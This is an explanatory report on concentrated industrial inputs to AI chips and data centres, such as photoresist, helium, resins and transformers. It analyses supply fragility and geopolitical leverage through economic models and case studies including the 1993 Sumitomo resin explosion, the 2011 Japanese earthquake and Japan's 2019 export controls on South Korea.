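# Little-known industrial inputs to AI hardware: supply disruptions and control over AI

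## How the inputs are used, and how fragility differs from leverage

Companies train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems on AI accelerators, chips that perform very large numbers of calculations in parallel. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Making an accelerator and supplying it with power requires many industrial products, including high-purity quartz, neon, helium, light-sensitive chemicals, glass cloth, insulating film and large power transformers. Few people outside the industry have heard of the companies that make them, and for several of these products, one company or region provides most of the world's supply.

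This dependence creates fragility and leverage. Fragility is the risk that an explosion, a storm or a war will stop an input from arriving and reduce output, whether or not anyone intended that. Leverage is the ability of a supplier or government to change another party's conduct by withholding an input or threatening to. Both result from concentrated supply, and discussions of "chokepoints" often treat them as the same thing.

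The difference matters for AI governance. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is, and cites an argument by Sastry and colleagues that computing power is unusually easy to govern because outsiders can detect and count it, sellers can deny people access to it, and very few companies produce it. Chips may fit that description, but it is less obvious that a cylinder of neon does. Whether the little-known inputs fit it determines whether they give anyone a usable means of governing advanced AI or mainly make its supply easy to interrupt.

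### From quartz to a powered data centre

The chip supply chain begins with quartz, one of the most common minerals in the earth's crust. Smelters turn it into silicon metal, and chemical plants purify the metal into polysilicon, the raw form of chip-grade silicon. A crystal grower melts the polysilicon in a crucible and pulls out a single large crystal. Saws cut the crystal into wafers, the thin discs that chips are built on. The crucible is made of high-purity quartz, a much rarer grade than smelters use, so that it doesn't contaminate the molten silicon.

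The wafers go to a fab, or chip factory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's accelerators, sorts the materials it buys into wafers, chemicals, lithographic materials, gases, and slurries, pads and discs for polishing. A fab builds each chip layer by layer. For every patterned layer, it coats the wafer with photoresist, a liquid that becomes easier or harder to dissolve where light strikes it. A lithography machine then projects a photomask's pattern onto the coating. Neon makes up most of the gas in the deep-ultraviolet lasers that expose many of these layers. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet machines, which produce their light from tin and are made only by the Dutch company ASML.

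Fabs then use hydrogen fluoride to etch away silicon dioxide, the insulator they grow on silicon, according to McKinsey's *Creating a thriving chemical semiconductor supply chain in America*. Helium cools equipment and wafers and helps keep the surroundings clean during lithography and etching, according to CTech's *The AI revolution has a supply chain problem*. Tungsten fills the tiny contacts between the transistors and the wiring above them, and copper forms the wiring. Polishing slurry flattens each layer so the next one prints in focus.

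In advanced packaging, a manufacturer sets a finished processor die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. The assembly then goes onto a substrate, the small layered board that connects a packaged chip to the circuit board beneath it. The trade press, including Supply Chain Connect's *The 2026 Supply Chain Supercycle*, repeatedly mentions two materials in the substrate. T-glass, a special glass-fibre cloth, keeps the substrate from warping in the heat, and Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF) insulates its layers of copper wiring from one another. Epoxy resin seals the package against moisture and damage.

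Server makers mount the packages on circuit boards and add other specialised materials. Gallium compounds go into power-conversion chips and lasers for optical links, germanium goes into optical fibre, and rare-earth magnets drive the motors of cooling fans and pumps. Even a finished data centre full of accelerators cannot run without a large power transformer, which lowers the voltage of electricity from the transmission grid to a level that the site can distribute.

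The effect of a shortage depends on when the input is used. A fab consumes gases, acids and photoresist every day, so losing them halts production at existing plants. A data centre buys its transformers once, so a shortage delays new sites but does not affect those already running. Accelerators already in use need no more neon or photoresist, so they keep running if supplies of either stop.

### Why so few companies make each input

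These inputs cost little compared with the price of a chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the estimated production cost of a recent Nvidia accelerator. Memory costs about $2,900, advanced packaging costs $1,100, and the processor die accounts for less than 15 percent of the total. Gases and chemicals are included in these categories, not listed separately. Nguyen (2026), in *What helium reveals about the next chip shortage*, puts helium at roughly $10 per advanced wafer. Since a wafer yields dozens of large dies, that comes to less than a dollar per die.

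Akimitsu gives this observation a formula. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and x the quantity that goes into each unit. The input's cost share is then

θ = p·x / C

and a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by that percentage times θ. For an input that makes up 0.1 percent of the cost, even a doubling of the price adds only about 0.1 percent. As θ approaches zero, price stops mattering and quantity is all that remains: if the input does not come, the factory cannot make the product at any price. Akimitsu therefore locates the threat from these inputs in their loss and treats a higher price as a minor matter.

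An input's tiny share of total cost also discourages competition. In normal times a chipmaker saves almost nothing by finding a cheaper source of photoresist or helium, and the market may be too small to pay for a second plant. An established producer can also cut its price until a newcomer gives up. Akimitsu's example is gallium, which Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing when cheaper Chinese metal appeared.

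Purity is another barrier, because fabs limit some contaminants to parts per billion or parts per trillion, and few chemical companies can meet those limits batch after batch. A supplier that can must still pass qualification, the months or years of testing before a chipmaker accepts a new material or supplier. TSMC requires its wafer suppliers to pass stringent certification and periodically audits their quality systems. This caution is reasonable, because one bad batch of a cheap chemical can ruin wafers worth far more. But because qualification takes so long, a new supplier with the right product and spare capacity may be unable to help in the first months of a shortage.

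Some inputs have the added problem of being by-products, which *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) lists among the causes of exposure in critical raw materials. Helium comes out of the ground with natural gas, and refiners recover gallium from the ores they process for aluminium. A higher helium price does little to make an energy company produce more gas. But producers can sometimes recover more of a by-product from the material they already process. Western refiners process about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product in making aluminium, and recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing aluminium and zinc operations could yield five times current gallium production if their owners installed recovery equipment.

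This kind of concentration can develop without anyone planning it, because one large plant that serves the world usually costs less than several small ones. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) makes the general point that diversification increases resilience but requires redundancy and lowers efficiency. A buyer who wants a second source has to pay for it every year, but may need it only about once a decade.

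### Single sources, concentrated sources and full factories

A single-source input has only one supplier that makes it at the required quality and volume. A concentrated input comes from a few suppliers or one region, so one event can remove much of the supply. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines are single-source. High-purity industrial gases are concentrated; *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products as suppliers. Counting suppliers can be misleading, because a rival that has not passed qualification cannot immediately help a fab, and two qualified suppliers that buy the same resin from one plant are effectively a single source.

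Akimitsu compares markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which sums the squares of all market shares and multiplies the result by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. High-bandwidth memory, with three makers, scores 4,174, equivalent to about 2.4 equal-sized suppliers. Usage of leading AI models scores about 1,150. Primary gallium scores 9,804, close to ASML's score, because China produces about 99 percent of it.

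The last two scores look similar but describe different risks, because ASML's counts companies and gallium's counts countries. If Chinese gallium comes from several refineries, a fire at one removes only part of the supply, but the Chinese government can still stop nearly all of it. Judging fragility therefore requires counting plants, ports and mines, while judging leverage requires counting the parties with the authority to refuse a sale.

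Shortages also differ in whether anything has gone wrong at the supplier. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* reports both kinds. Helium was in surplus in 2025, until attacks on a Qatari complex with about 30 percent of world supply interrupted deliveries. For microchips, two portfolio managers at the investment company BlackRock attributed a 17-fold price rise within a year to booming demand and thought commentators were wrong to blame supply. The T-glass shortage resembles the microchip shortage, since the main T-glass producer kept working but could not make enough.

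Stockpiles can carry a fab through a temporary interruption. But if demand outgrows capacity year after year, they only delay the shortage, and producers have to build new factories to end it. A producer with more orders than it can fill also has to choose which customers to supply, which gives it some influence over them even if it never threatens anyone.

### How long stocks last

The size of a stockpile says little by itself. Days of cover measure how long stocks last once deliveries, recycling and replacement supplies are counted:

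T = S / (D − R − A)

S is the stock, and D, R and A are the amounts a factory needs, recycles and still receives each day. The denominator is the daily shortfall.

A hypothetical fab needs 100 units of a gas a day, holds 6,000 units and recycles nothing. With no deliveries, its stock would last 60 days. If a disruption instead cuts deliveries to 35 units a day, the shortfall is 65 units a day and the stock lasts about 92 days. If the fab can also recycle 20 units a day and buy 30 more from new suppliers, the shortfall drops to 15 units a day and the stock lasts 400 days. With at least 15 more units a day, there is no shortfall and the disruption never stops production, although the fab may pay heavily for its gas.

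Small daily flows can matter more than large stores. Doubling the original stock to 12,000 units would have raised cover only from 92 days to about 185, while recycling and new purchases raised it to 400. The timing of these measures is just as important. If qualification and installation take 60 days, the fab uses 3,900 units while it waits and the remaining 2,100 last another 140 days, which makes 200 days in total. If they take 100 days, the stock runs out and the line stops before the measures take effect.

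Published figures rarely separate these terms. Supply Chain Connect reports an expert estimate that fabs had about 45 days of buffer stock when the Gulf helium supply failed in 2026, but doesn't say how much recycling or continued delivery the estimate assumed. An industry average can also hide large differences between fabs, such as one with two weeks of stock and another with six months. In April 2026, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company held safety stock, which is S, and bought from several suppliers in different regions, which protects A. He expected no near-term effect on operations (Business Recorder, *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in ‘near term’*, 2026).

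### Why replacement gets easier with time

The formula treats the daily need as fixed, but a producer can often use less of an input or switch to another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a producer can do this. It is the percentage by which the producer changes the ratio between two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If the elasticity is zero, the producer needs the inputs in fixed proportions, such as one engine for each car.

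A low elasticity of substitution has very different effects from an elasticity of zero. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) illustrates this with Germany's loss of Russian natural gas in 2022. Its simplest model combines gas, with a share of about 1 percent, and all other inputs into national output. If the elasticity is zero, a 20 percent loss of gas reduces output by 20 percent, however small the share of gas in total cost. At an elasticity of 0.05, output falls by 2.7 percent, and at 1 it falls by 0.2 percent. A low elasticity protects output less when the cut is larger. If we halve the gas supply in the same equation and keep the elasticity at 0.05, output falls by about 36 percent.

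Chipmaking may not have even that much flexibility. McKinsey describes many chipmaking chemicals as so specialised that they have no substitute, which is probably right for a single step in a fab. Moll and colleagues accept that a single production process may have almost no flexibility, but argue that an economy as a whole adapts far better, because users with alternatives free up supply for those without, and companies import products they can no longer make. German industry cut its gas use by 26 percent, and total industrial production fell only slightly.

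The lesson applies to some chip inputs better than to others. Helium also cools hospital scanners and fills balloons, and chipmakers can outbid many other buyers because it is such a small part of their costs. They can't do the same for advanced photoresist, because it has no large group of users outside the chip industry.

The elasticity rises with time in either case. Moll and colleagues point out that a glassworks cannot convert a furnace from gas to oil overnight but can do so given enough time. A fab can likewise test another supplier's acid, install recycling equipment or rewrite a process step. In *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities*, Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023) studied a related quantity, the response of trade flows to tariffs. They found that a one percent tariff increase reduced trade by 0.76 percent in the short run and about 2 percent in the long run,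 with full adjustment taking seven to ten years.

Manufacturers do much of their adjusting by using less of the same material. Akimitsu reports that rare-earth use per unit has fallen nearly 30 percent since 2010, while manufacturers have mostly kept copper even at prices that analysts expected would make them switch to aluminium. Forecasters who consider only whether a substitute exists will miss these savings.

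### What leverage requires beyond fragility

A fragile supply becomes a means of control only under five further conditions. These concern the holder's ability to withhold the input, its choice of target, the timing, the holder's own losses and what it demands. Russia's use of gas exports in 2022 is a useful comparison because Moll and colleagues document both the threat and its results.

An input gives leverage only if somebody can withhold it and offer to restore it in return for a concession. An earthquake that closes a plant disrupts supply without meeting this condition. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that a state needs jurisdiction over the hub of a network, and laws and agencies that let it act. In their account, the United States and its allies could together cut foreign banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments. The United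 States could also collect information through the internet, but it had no domestic institutions for shutting other countries out of it. If several governments each control part of a supply, they have to agree before any of them can cut it off.

A supplier can effectively withhold an input only if it controls nearly all of it, because otherwise the target can buy elsewhere. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that a country with 95 percent of an input has far more power than one with 85 percent, because a medium-sized economy can often meet its needs from the remaining 15 percent. This argument is weaker when the target accounts for most of the demand, since a small alternative supplier could supply a small chip industry but would make little difference to Taiwan's.

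To have leverage, the holder of an input must be able to single out its target. Russia's state gas company, Gazprom, stopped deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria while still supplying other customers, which was easy because the gas travelled by pipeline. Traders can resell bottled gas, so the holder needs export licences, truthful information about the final user and some way to verify it. Singling out an AI developer is also difficult because the same neon and hydrogen fluoride are used to make phone chips, car chips and AI accelerators. A government that withheld them from a fab to slow one developer would harm all of the fab's customers.

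A cut-off gives leverage only if it takes effect before the target adapts. In the invented fab, a cut-off takes 92 days to affect production. It fails if a new supplier qualifies within 80 days, but if qualification takes 200 days, the holder can cause more than three months of lost production. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) note in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* that buyers who expect a threat change their plans before anyone carries it out. This makes repeated threats less effective, because each one gives the next target a reason to hold more stock.

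However, a supplier's leverage depends on what the target believes when the threat is made. Russia had leverage over Germany for as long as Germany feared a gas cut-off. Studies financed by German unions and business associations predicted that a cut-off would cost 6 to 12 percent of output. After the cut-off, the economy shrank by half a percent or less in each of two winter quarters. Moll and colleagues, who had themselves predicted manageable costs, conclude that German leaders probably overestimated their dependence and treated Russia more cautiously than they had to.

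The holder of an input must be able to withstand the consequences of withholding it. Lost sales of a cheap input do little harm to a large state, though they may ruin the company that makes it. Retaliation is the greater danger. *International Power* (2025) models a target that can threaten to cut off supplies in return, so leverage depends on which side needs the other more. A country that withholds photoresist may run short of the chips that its customers made with it.

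Finally, the target must be able to meet the demand and must prefer doing so to losing the input. Clayton and colleagues treat this preference as the upper limit on economic power, since a target refuses any demand that would harm it more than the threatened punishment. Russia's demand that customers pay for gas in roubles was specific and possible to meet, but Poland and Bulgaria still refused and lost their deliveries. A demand to stop training a powerful AI system would harm a government or company far more than a change of currency, and the holder would find compliance much harder to check. The target must also expect deliveries to resume if it complies. A buyer that expects to be cut off regardless has every reason to look for another supplier before its stock runs out.

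## Specialty chemicals: accidents from 1993 to 2011 and Japan's controls of 2019

### The resin plant explosion of 1993

On 4 July 1993, an explosion shut down Sumitomo Chemical's epoxy resin plant in Niihama, in western Japan. Packaging plants used the resin to mould the plastic housings around finished chips. The safety researchers Wakakura and Tamura, in *Explosion of a DMSO recovery drum caused due to foreign material contamination*, trace the accident to a drum of recovered solvent. They believe that other chemicals leaked into the drum through a valve and set off a runaway reaction. The solvent heated from its normal 40°C to 78°C. Workers tried to drain and cool the drum, but it exploded, killing one person and injuring three.

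The plant had been making 50 to 60 percent of the world's supply of this resin, and Sumitomo estimated that about 80 percent of chips used it. Some later accounts overstate the plant's share. *Fire at SK hynix Plant in Wuxi, China*, by the memory-chip analyst Handy, puts it above 90 percent and dates the explosion to 1992.

This concentration came from ordinary competition. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, explained in August 1993 that the resin was a standard compound, so producers could not make theirs stand out. A price war in the late 1980s left Sumitomo as the only major survivor, and Dow Chemical closed its plant in 1991. Sumitomo kept its production in one factory for economies of scale and accepted the risk.

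Memory prices rose long before anyone ran out of resin. Within about a week of the explosion, distributors were asking $65 to $72 for a one-megabyte memory module that had cost $33. Tech Monitor judged this to be panic, because other resin makers were running well below capacity and chip companies generally had vats of resin in their warehouses. Large computer makers also had plenty of memory in stock, but small firms that assembled a few dozen machines a day did not. Handy adds that a memory shortage was developing before the explosion and lasted until the end of 1995 for other reasons. The explosion therefore probably made prices rise sooner and more steeply, but did not cause the whole increase.

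Most chip companies held one or two months of resin. By August, Sumitomo had arranged to buy more than half its usual output from other Japanese producers. If the plant had made 60 percent of the world's resin and other producers replaced half of that at once, world supply would have been 30 percent below normal needs. By the days-of-cover formula, stocks of 30 to 60 days would then have lasted 100 to 200 days, until some time between mid-October and late January. Hitachi expected to run out after October, which fits this range. Without the replacement resin, the same stocks would have run out between late August and mid-October.

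Sumitomo had two production lines, and the less damaged one looked able to restart by December. According to Tech Monitor, an analyst at Baring Securities still saw a risk of shortages from early November to January, although Nippon Kayaku, Dainippon Ink & Chemicals and a Taiwanese producer were raising output. Sumitomo restarted production before the end of the year. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, then announced that the restart would prevent the shortage, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*. Wakakura and Tamura also credit the fairly quick restart. But the plant was down for longer than stocks alone would have lasted, so the rival producers' spare capacity mattered at least as much.

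Chip output does not seem to have fallen. The association expected world chip shipments to grow 29 percent in 1993, to $77.3 billion. Higher memory prices explain part of that growth, but shipments could hardly have grown so fast with a serious shortage of housings.

Sumitomo had also asked Dow to reopen its plant. Dow put the cost at $3 million to $5 million and wanted Sumitomo to commit to five years of purchases, which Sumitomo was reluctant to do. Even during the emergency, neither company wanted to pay for a second source that might be unprofitable once the first one recovered.

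### Wafers and BT resin after the 2011 earthquake

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 interrupted the supply of several chip materials. Shin-Etsu Chemical stopped its wafer plant at Shirakawa, in Fukushima prefecture, which had about 20 percent of world capacity, and the American company MEMC stopped its plant at Utsunomiya. Jelinek (2011) estimated in *Japan earthquake suspends supply of raw material* that the two plants together made a quarter of the world's chip wafers.

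The earthquake also affected Mitsubishi Gas Chemical and Hitachi Chemical, the two main producers of bismaleimide-triazine (BT) resin, a heat-resistant plastic used in package substrates. Together they made more than 80 percent of the world's supply, according to TrendForce's *DRAM supply chain were affected* (2011). Mitsubishi Gas Chemical's damaged plant was in the same part of Fukushima as Shin-Etsu's wafer plant. A chipmaker that checked its wafer and resin suppliers separately could easily have missed that one earthquake might stop both.

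Early forecasts were too gloomy. One analyst at the research company iSuppli didn't expect the Shirakawa plant to return to full production until October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disaster in Japan exposes supply chain flaw* (2011). But Shin-Etsu restarted part of the plant on 20 April and aimed to reach its old output by late June or July, as CHEManager's *Shin-Etsu Aims To Lift Output At Quake-Hit Plant By Late June* (2011) reported. MEMC aimed for full production of 300-millimetre wafers, the size that advanced fabs use, by mid-May, according to Solar Power Management's *MEMC resumes wafer production in Japan*.

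Mitsubishi Gas Chemical planned to make a quarter of its usual volume of BT materials in April, mainly for mobile devices, and to have full capacity ready from the beginning of May, according to Evertiq's *MGC starts full production of BT materials in May*. Substrate makers said in April that both resin companies were recovering faster than expected, according to Lee's *Major BT resin producers recovering from Japan earthquake, say IC substrate makers*.

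World shipments of silicon wafers rose by nearly 5 percent in the quarter after the earthquake, from 2,287 million square inches in the first quarter of 2011 (Semiconductor Digest, *Silicon semiconductor wafer shipments edged up from Q1 2010 to Q1 2011*) to 2,393 million in the second (SEMI, *Increase in Second Quarter 2012 Silicon Wafer Shipments*, 2012). They had risen by almost 7 percent between the same two quarters of 2010, so the earthquake may have slowed growth a little. Shipments fell by 3 percent over 2011 as a whole, but SEMI, the industry association, attributed the loss of momentum to economic uncertainty in the second half of the year (*Silicon Wafer Revenues Up in 2011*, 2012). Shipments can come out of stock, so these figures do not measure how much production was lost to the earthquake.

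World totals also don't show which buyers ran short. Analysts expected Shin-Etsu to supply its largest customers first, including Toshiba and TSMC. Grace Semiconductor, a small chip manufacturer in Shanghai, got two-thirds of its wafers from Japan and had much less reason to expect priority. Small buyers had also been the most exposed in 1993.

Carmakers suffered more from a similar dependence. The Japanese company Hitachi made more than half of the world's supply of an air-flow sensor that sold for about $90. PSA Peugeot-Citroën usually kept only ten days' supply and had to cut production when deliveries slowed. By contrast, analysts thought chipmakers had enough 300-millimetre wafers to last through May, more than two months after the earthquake. By then, MEMC was due to be back at full production and Shin-Etsu had restarted part of its plant.

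Mitsubishi Gas Chemical later took the more expensive precaution of making BT materials in a second country. The company's *MGC to Expand Capacity at Electronic Materials & Overseas Production Subsidiary* (2023) describes its plant in Thailand as part of its business continuity plan.

### How quickly firms replaced lost supplies

The earthquake gave economists an unusual chance to measure the elasticity of substitution. When a firm's imports and output both fall, it is normally hard to tell whether a shortage contributed or customers were just buying less. An earthquake in Japan cuts supplies to a factory in Ohio without affecting demand for what the factory makes.

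Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, linked confidential US customs records to data on who owned each importing firm. They separated parts and materials from finished goods and compared monthly imports with monthly output. American subsidiaries of Japanese companies relied most on Japanese inputs, and their output fell immediately, by about as much as their imports. Their estimated elasticity of substitution was 0.2 between different materials and 0.03 between materials and the combination of labour and capital. For other firms that used Japanese inputs, the elasticity between materials was 0.42 to 0.62.

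These estimates imply that firms could do very little in the first months. However, the estimates mostly describe subsidiaries buying from their parent companies, often parts designed for one product. A fab may have more choice when it buys hydrogen fluoride from an outside supplier, and less when it buys a resist tuned to its own process. Boehm and colleagues also warn that such elasticities depend on the length and type of the disruption.

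Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the effects of the same earthquake through supply chains inside Japan. They used a credit agency's records of suppliers and customers for about half of all Japanese firms to compare the sales growth of firms close to the disaster area in the supply network with that of firms further away. Having a supplier in the disaster area reduced a firm's sales growth by 3.8 percentage points over the following year, and having a customer there reduced it by 3.1 points. The disruption also spread beyond direct customers, as firms whose suppliers bought from the disaster area lost 2.8 points.

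The four worst-affected prefectures produced only 4.6 percent of Japan's output, yet Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster lowered national growth by 0.47 percentage points. In a version of their model without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the loss was 0.21 points. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between different materials of about 1.18 over one year, several times the figure for Japanese subsidiaries in the United States. They also cite Peter and Ruane's study of Indian factories, which found elasticities of 4.7 to 8 over seven years, though for much broader categories of material. The studies differ too much to compare their estimates directly, but the estimates are higher over longer periods.

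The equation that Moll and colleagues used for German gas shows how these elasticities could affect a chip input. If an input makes up 1 percent of a producer's costs and 90 percent of it disappears, output falls by about 68 percent at an elasticity of 0.2, about 5 percent at 0.62, and about 2 percent at 1.18. This is only an illustration, since the earthquake studies did not measure any single chemical. But it suggests that a supplier's power to do harm may depend mostly on the first few months, and that a few months of stock can remove much of that power.

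Barrot and Sauvagnat, in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied how natural disasters in the United States affected the sales of large listed companies. Disasters at suppliers caused substantial losses for their customers, especially when the suppliers made specialised inputs that were hard to replace. The losses then spread to the customers' other suppliers. For example, a fab that runs out of photoresist also stops buying wafers and gases, so the makers of those materials soon lose sales too.

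Sumitomo's resin, a standard compound that several companies made, was close to one end of this range, and photoresist for the most advanced chips is close to the other.

### Photoresist and the contaminated batch of 2019

Most resists for deep-ultraviolet light contain three active ingredients. The first is a polymer with protective chemical groups that stop it from dissolving in the alkaline liquid that fabs use as a developer. The second releases acid when light strikes it. The third is a small amount of a base, which neutralises acid that strays outside the pattern.

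A fab spins the liquid photoresist into a thin, even film on the wafer and bakes it to drive off the solvent. The lithography machine then projects the pattern, and acid forms wherever light lands. In a second bake, the acid strips the protective groups from the polymer. The acid is a catalyst and is not used up, so one molecule can remove many groups. Chemists call this chemical amplification. It allows the machine to expose wafers quickly with little light, but acid that drifts during the bake blurs the edges of the pattern. After the bake, a developer washes away the exposed areas and leaves a stencil for etching.

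Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light makes this balance much harder to achieve. Each EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a photon from the lasers used for the finest deep-ultraviolet work, so the same dose of energy contains about one-fourteenth as many photons. With so few photons landing on each feature, chance variation can leave a line broken or a hole closed. The photons also knock electrons loose in the film, and these electrons trigger most of the acid release, some of it a few nanometres from where the photon landed. A resist maker can get smoother edges by making the film less sensitive, but each wafer then needs more light and the fab makes fewer wafers per hour.

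A rival can buy a bottle of EUV resist, analyse it and still fail to reproduce it. The resist's performance depends on the range of polymer chain lengths, traces of additives and metal impurities at parts per trillion. It also depends on how well the formula suits the customer's film thickness, baking temperatures and etching steps. Testing a new formula requires time on an EUV machine, which costs well over $100 million, so newcomers need help from a chipmaker or a research centre such as imec in Belgium. A chipmaker with a working resist has little reason to help, since qualifying a new one takes up production equipment.

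Four Japanese companies, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm, dominate the market for EUV resist. JSR also owns Inpria, an American company whose tin-based resists absorb EUV light more strongly than ordinary polymers. The Korean company Dongjin Semichem entered the market in 2022, when Samsung began using its EUV resist in production. In 2024 Japan Investment Corporation, a fund backed by the Japanese government, bought JSR. This gives the government some influence as an owner, in addition to its existing power to license exports.

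An incident at TSMC in January 2019 showed that a defective delivery can do more harm than a missing one. A batch of photoresist ruined wafers at one of the company's fabs in Tainan, Taiwan. TSMC traced the problem to an ingredient that the supplier had treated abnormally, which had created a foreign polymer in the resist. The fab made 12- and 16-nanometre chips, the generation that Nvidia used for its GPUs at the time. TSMC scrapped the affected wafers and announced that the incident would reduce its first-quarter revenue by about $550 million. It expected to make up the lost production in the second quarter.

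If a delivery is late, a fab can hold its half-finished wafers and continue when the material comes, but a bad batch destroys wafers that have already been through weeks of processing. A larger stock doesn't help if it comes from the same batch. Buying from a second supplier limits the damage only if the fab notices the problem before it has coated thousands of wafers.

### Japan's export controls on South Korea

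Japan provided an early test of deliberate pressure six months later. In October 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans forced to work for it under Japanese colonial rule. Japan maintained that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. Relations worsened in December, when Tokyo accused a Korean destroyer of aiming its fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft (Heritage Foundation, 2019). A senior Japanese Foreign Ministry official warned of "responsive measures" if South Korea refused to cooperate in the dispute.

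On 1 July 2019, Japan's trade ministry announced controls on exports of three chemicals to South Korea. From 4 July, Japanese exporters had to apply for individual licences instead of using a general licence that covered many deliveries, and the ministry could take up to about 90 days to decide on each application. In August, Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners, which affected many more products. Japanese officials denied retaliating for the court ruling and attributed the controls to weaknesses in Korean export management.

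South Korea's dependence on Japan varied widely among the three chemicals. The import shares below are Korean trade figures for January to May 2019. The last column shows what *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) reports about Japanese exports to South Korea after July 2019.

| Chemical | Main use | Japan's share of Korean imports | Effect of the controls on exports |
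|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorinated polyimide | Transparent film for flexible displays | About 94 percent | No large decline |
| Photoresist | Patterning chips; the controls mainly concerned EUV grades | About 92 percent | No large decline |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etching and cleaning wafers | About 44 percent | Large decline |

Trade fell most in hydrogen fluoride, the chemical for which South Korea had depended least on Japan. Korean imports of it from Japan dropped from about $67 million in 2018 to less than $10 million in 2020. Licensing delays held back deliveries at first, but Korean chipmakers also switched quickly to other sources, and the Korean company Soulbrain expanded its production of high-purity hydrogen fluoride. The chipmakers had no comparable alternative for EUV resist, so they kept buying it from Japanese companies, and Japan kept approving the sales. The ministry granted its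 first licence in early August, about five weeks after announcing the controls. Stable trade can therefore mean that a buyer is still dependent on its supplier, while a large fall can be a sign that it has found other sources.

Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two large memory makers, kept their fabs running despite the controls. The value of Korean chip exports fell by about a quarter in 2019, but the decline had begun in late 2018, when memory prices dropped, and exports grew again in 2020. One market analyst had warned that the dispute might reduce South Korea's GDP by as much as 2.6 percent in 2020, according to ITIF (2020), an American technology policy institute. The pandemic also affected GDP that year, so the forecast can't be checked against the GDP figures, but it was based on much more disruption than the chipmakers experienced. The same was true of the most pessimistic forecasts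 for Germany after it lost Russian gas.

South Korea responded by promising more than 7 trillion won (roughly $6 billion) over seven years for a programme to make materials, parts and equipment at home. Koo, a scholar of public administration at Seoul National University, argues that ideology drove the policy's goals and tools more than science did. The success with hydrogen fluoride is consistent with this criticism, because chipmakers had strong reasons of their own to find another supplier and might have done so with much less public money. Korean companies made slower progress with advanced photoresist. South Korea gained some security from foreign producers outside Japan, including a joint venture between JSR and imec that made EUV resist in Belgium, and the American company DuPont, which announced in 2020 that it would develop and make EUV resist in South Korea.

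The dispute ended in March 2023. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, proposed that a Korean foundation, rather than the Japanese companies, pay the plaintiffs. Japan lifted the controls on the three chemicals later that month, and South Korea withdrew its complaint at the World Trade Organization. By July, each country had restored the other to its list of trusted trading partners.

### Did Japan gain leverage?

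Of the five conditions for leverage, Japan came closest to meeting the first, the ability to withhold the input. It had a licensing law, officials to enforce it and companies that controlled nearly all EUV resist. Japan had less control over hydrogen fluoride because other countries supplied more than half of South Korea's imports. Its control over resist was also incomplete, because its export licences did not directly control what a joint venture made in Belgium.

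Japan could also choose its target, but only roughly. An individual licence names the buyer, so officials could have treated Samsung differently from SK Hynix. But these two companies made most of the world's memory chips, so a real cut-off would have raised costs for phone, computer and server makers everywhere, including in Japan. A cut-off today would do even more damage to AI companies, because Samsung and SK Hynix are two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory for accelerators.

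Japan had more leverage with photoresist than with hydrogen fluoride, because Korean companies could qualify other sources of hydrogen fluoride within months but would have needed years to replace EUV resist. Japan never used this advantage. It made resist deliveries less certain but didn't stop them for long, so nobody learned how many weeks Samsung could have lasted without new supplies.

The controls harmed Japan beyond the lost sales of the chemicals. Korean consumers boycotted Japanese beer, clothing and cars, and by autumn the number of Korean visitors to Japan had fallen by more than half. South Korea also announced that it would end an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan, and did not suspend that decision until November. A country of Japan's size could bear this, but its chemical producers and tourist towns lost income because of a dispute over a court judgment.

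Japan was weakest on the last condition, a demand that the target can meet. Because Japan denied that the controls were connected with the court ruling, it could not openly offer to lift them in return for a settlement. The South Korean government also could not simply overrule its own Supreme Court. If the purpose really was to improve Korean export management, the controls were a regulatory measure and should be judged by whether that management improved.

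The argument that Japan nevertheless gained leverage rests mainly on the 2023 settlement. South Korea accepted an arrangement under which Japanese companies paid nothing, which was close to what Tokyo had wanted, and Japan then lifted the controls. Japan also showed that it could alarm a neighbouring country's largest industry by changing paperwork requirements, and every later Korean government has had to take that into account.

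But Yoon made the concession almost four years after Japan imposed the controls, when South Korea had already replaced most of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride. He had campaigned on better relations with Japan and wanted closer security cooperation against North Korea. Moon Jae-in, who was president in 2019, had answered the controls with countermeasures and made no comparable offer. The controls may have given Yoon one more reason to settle, but the change of government explains the timing much better.

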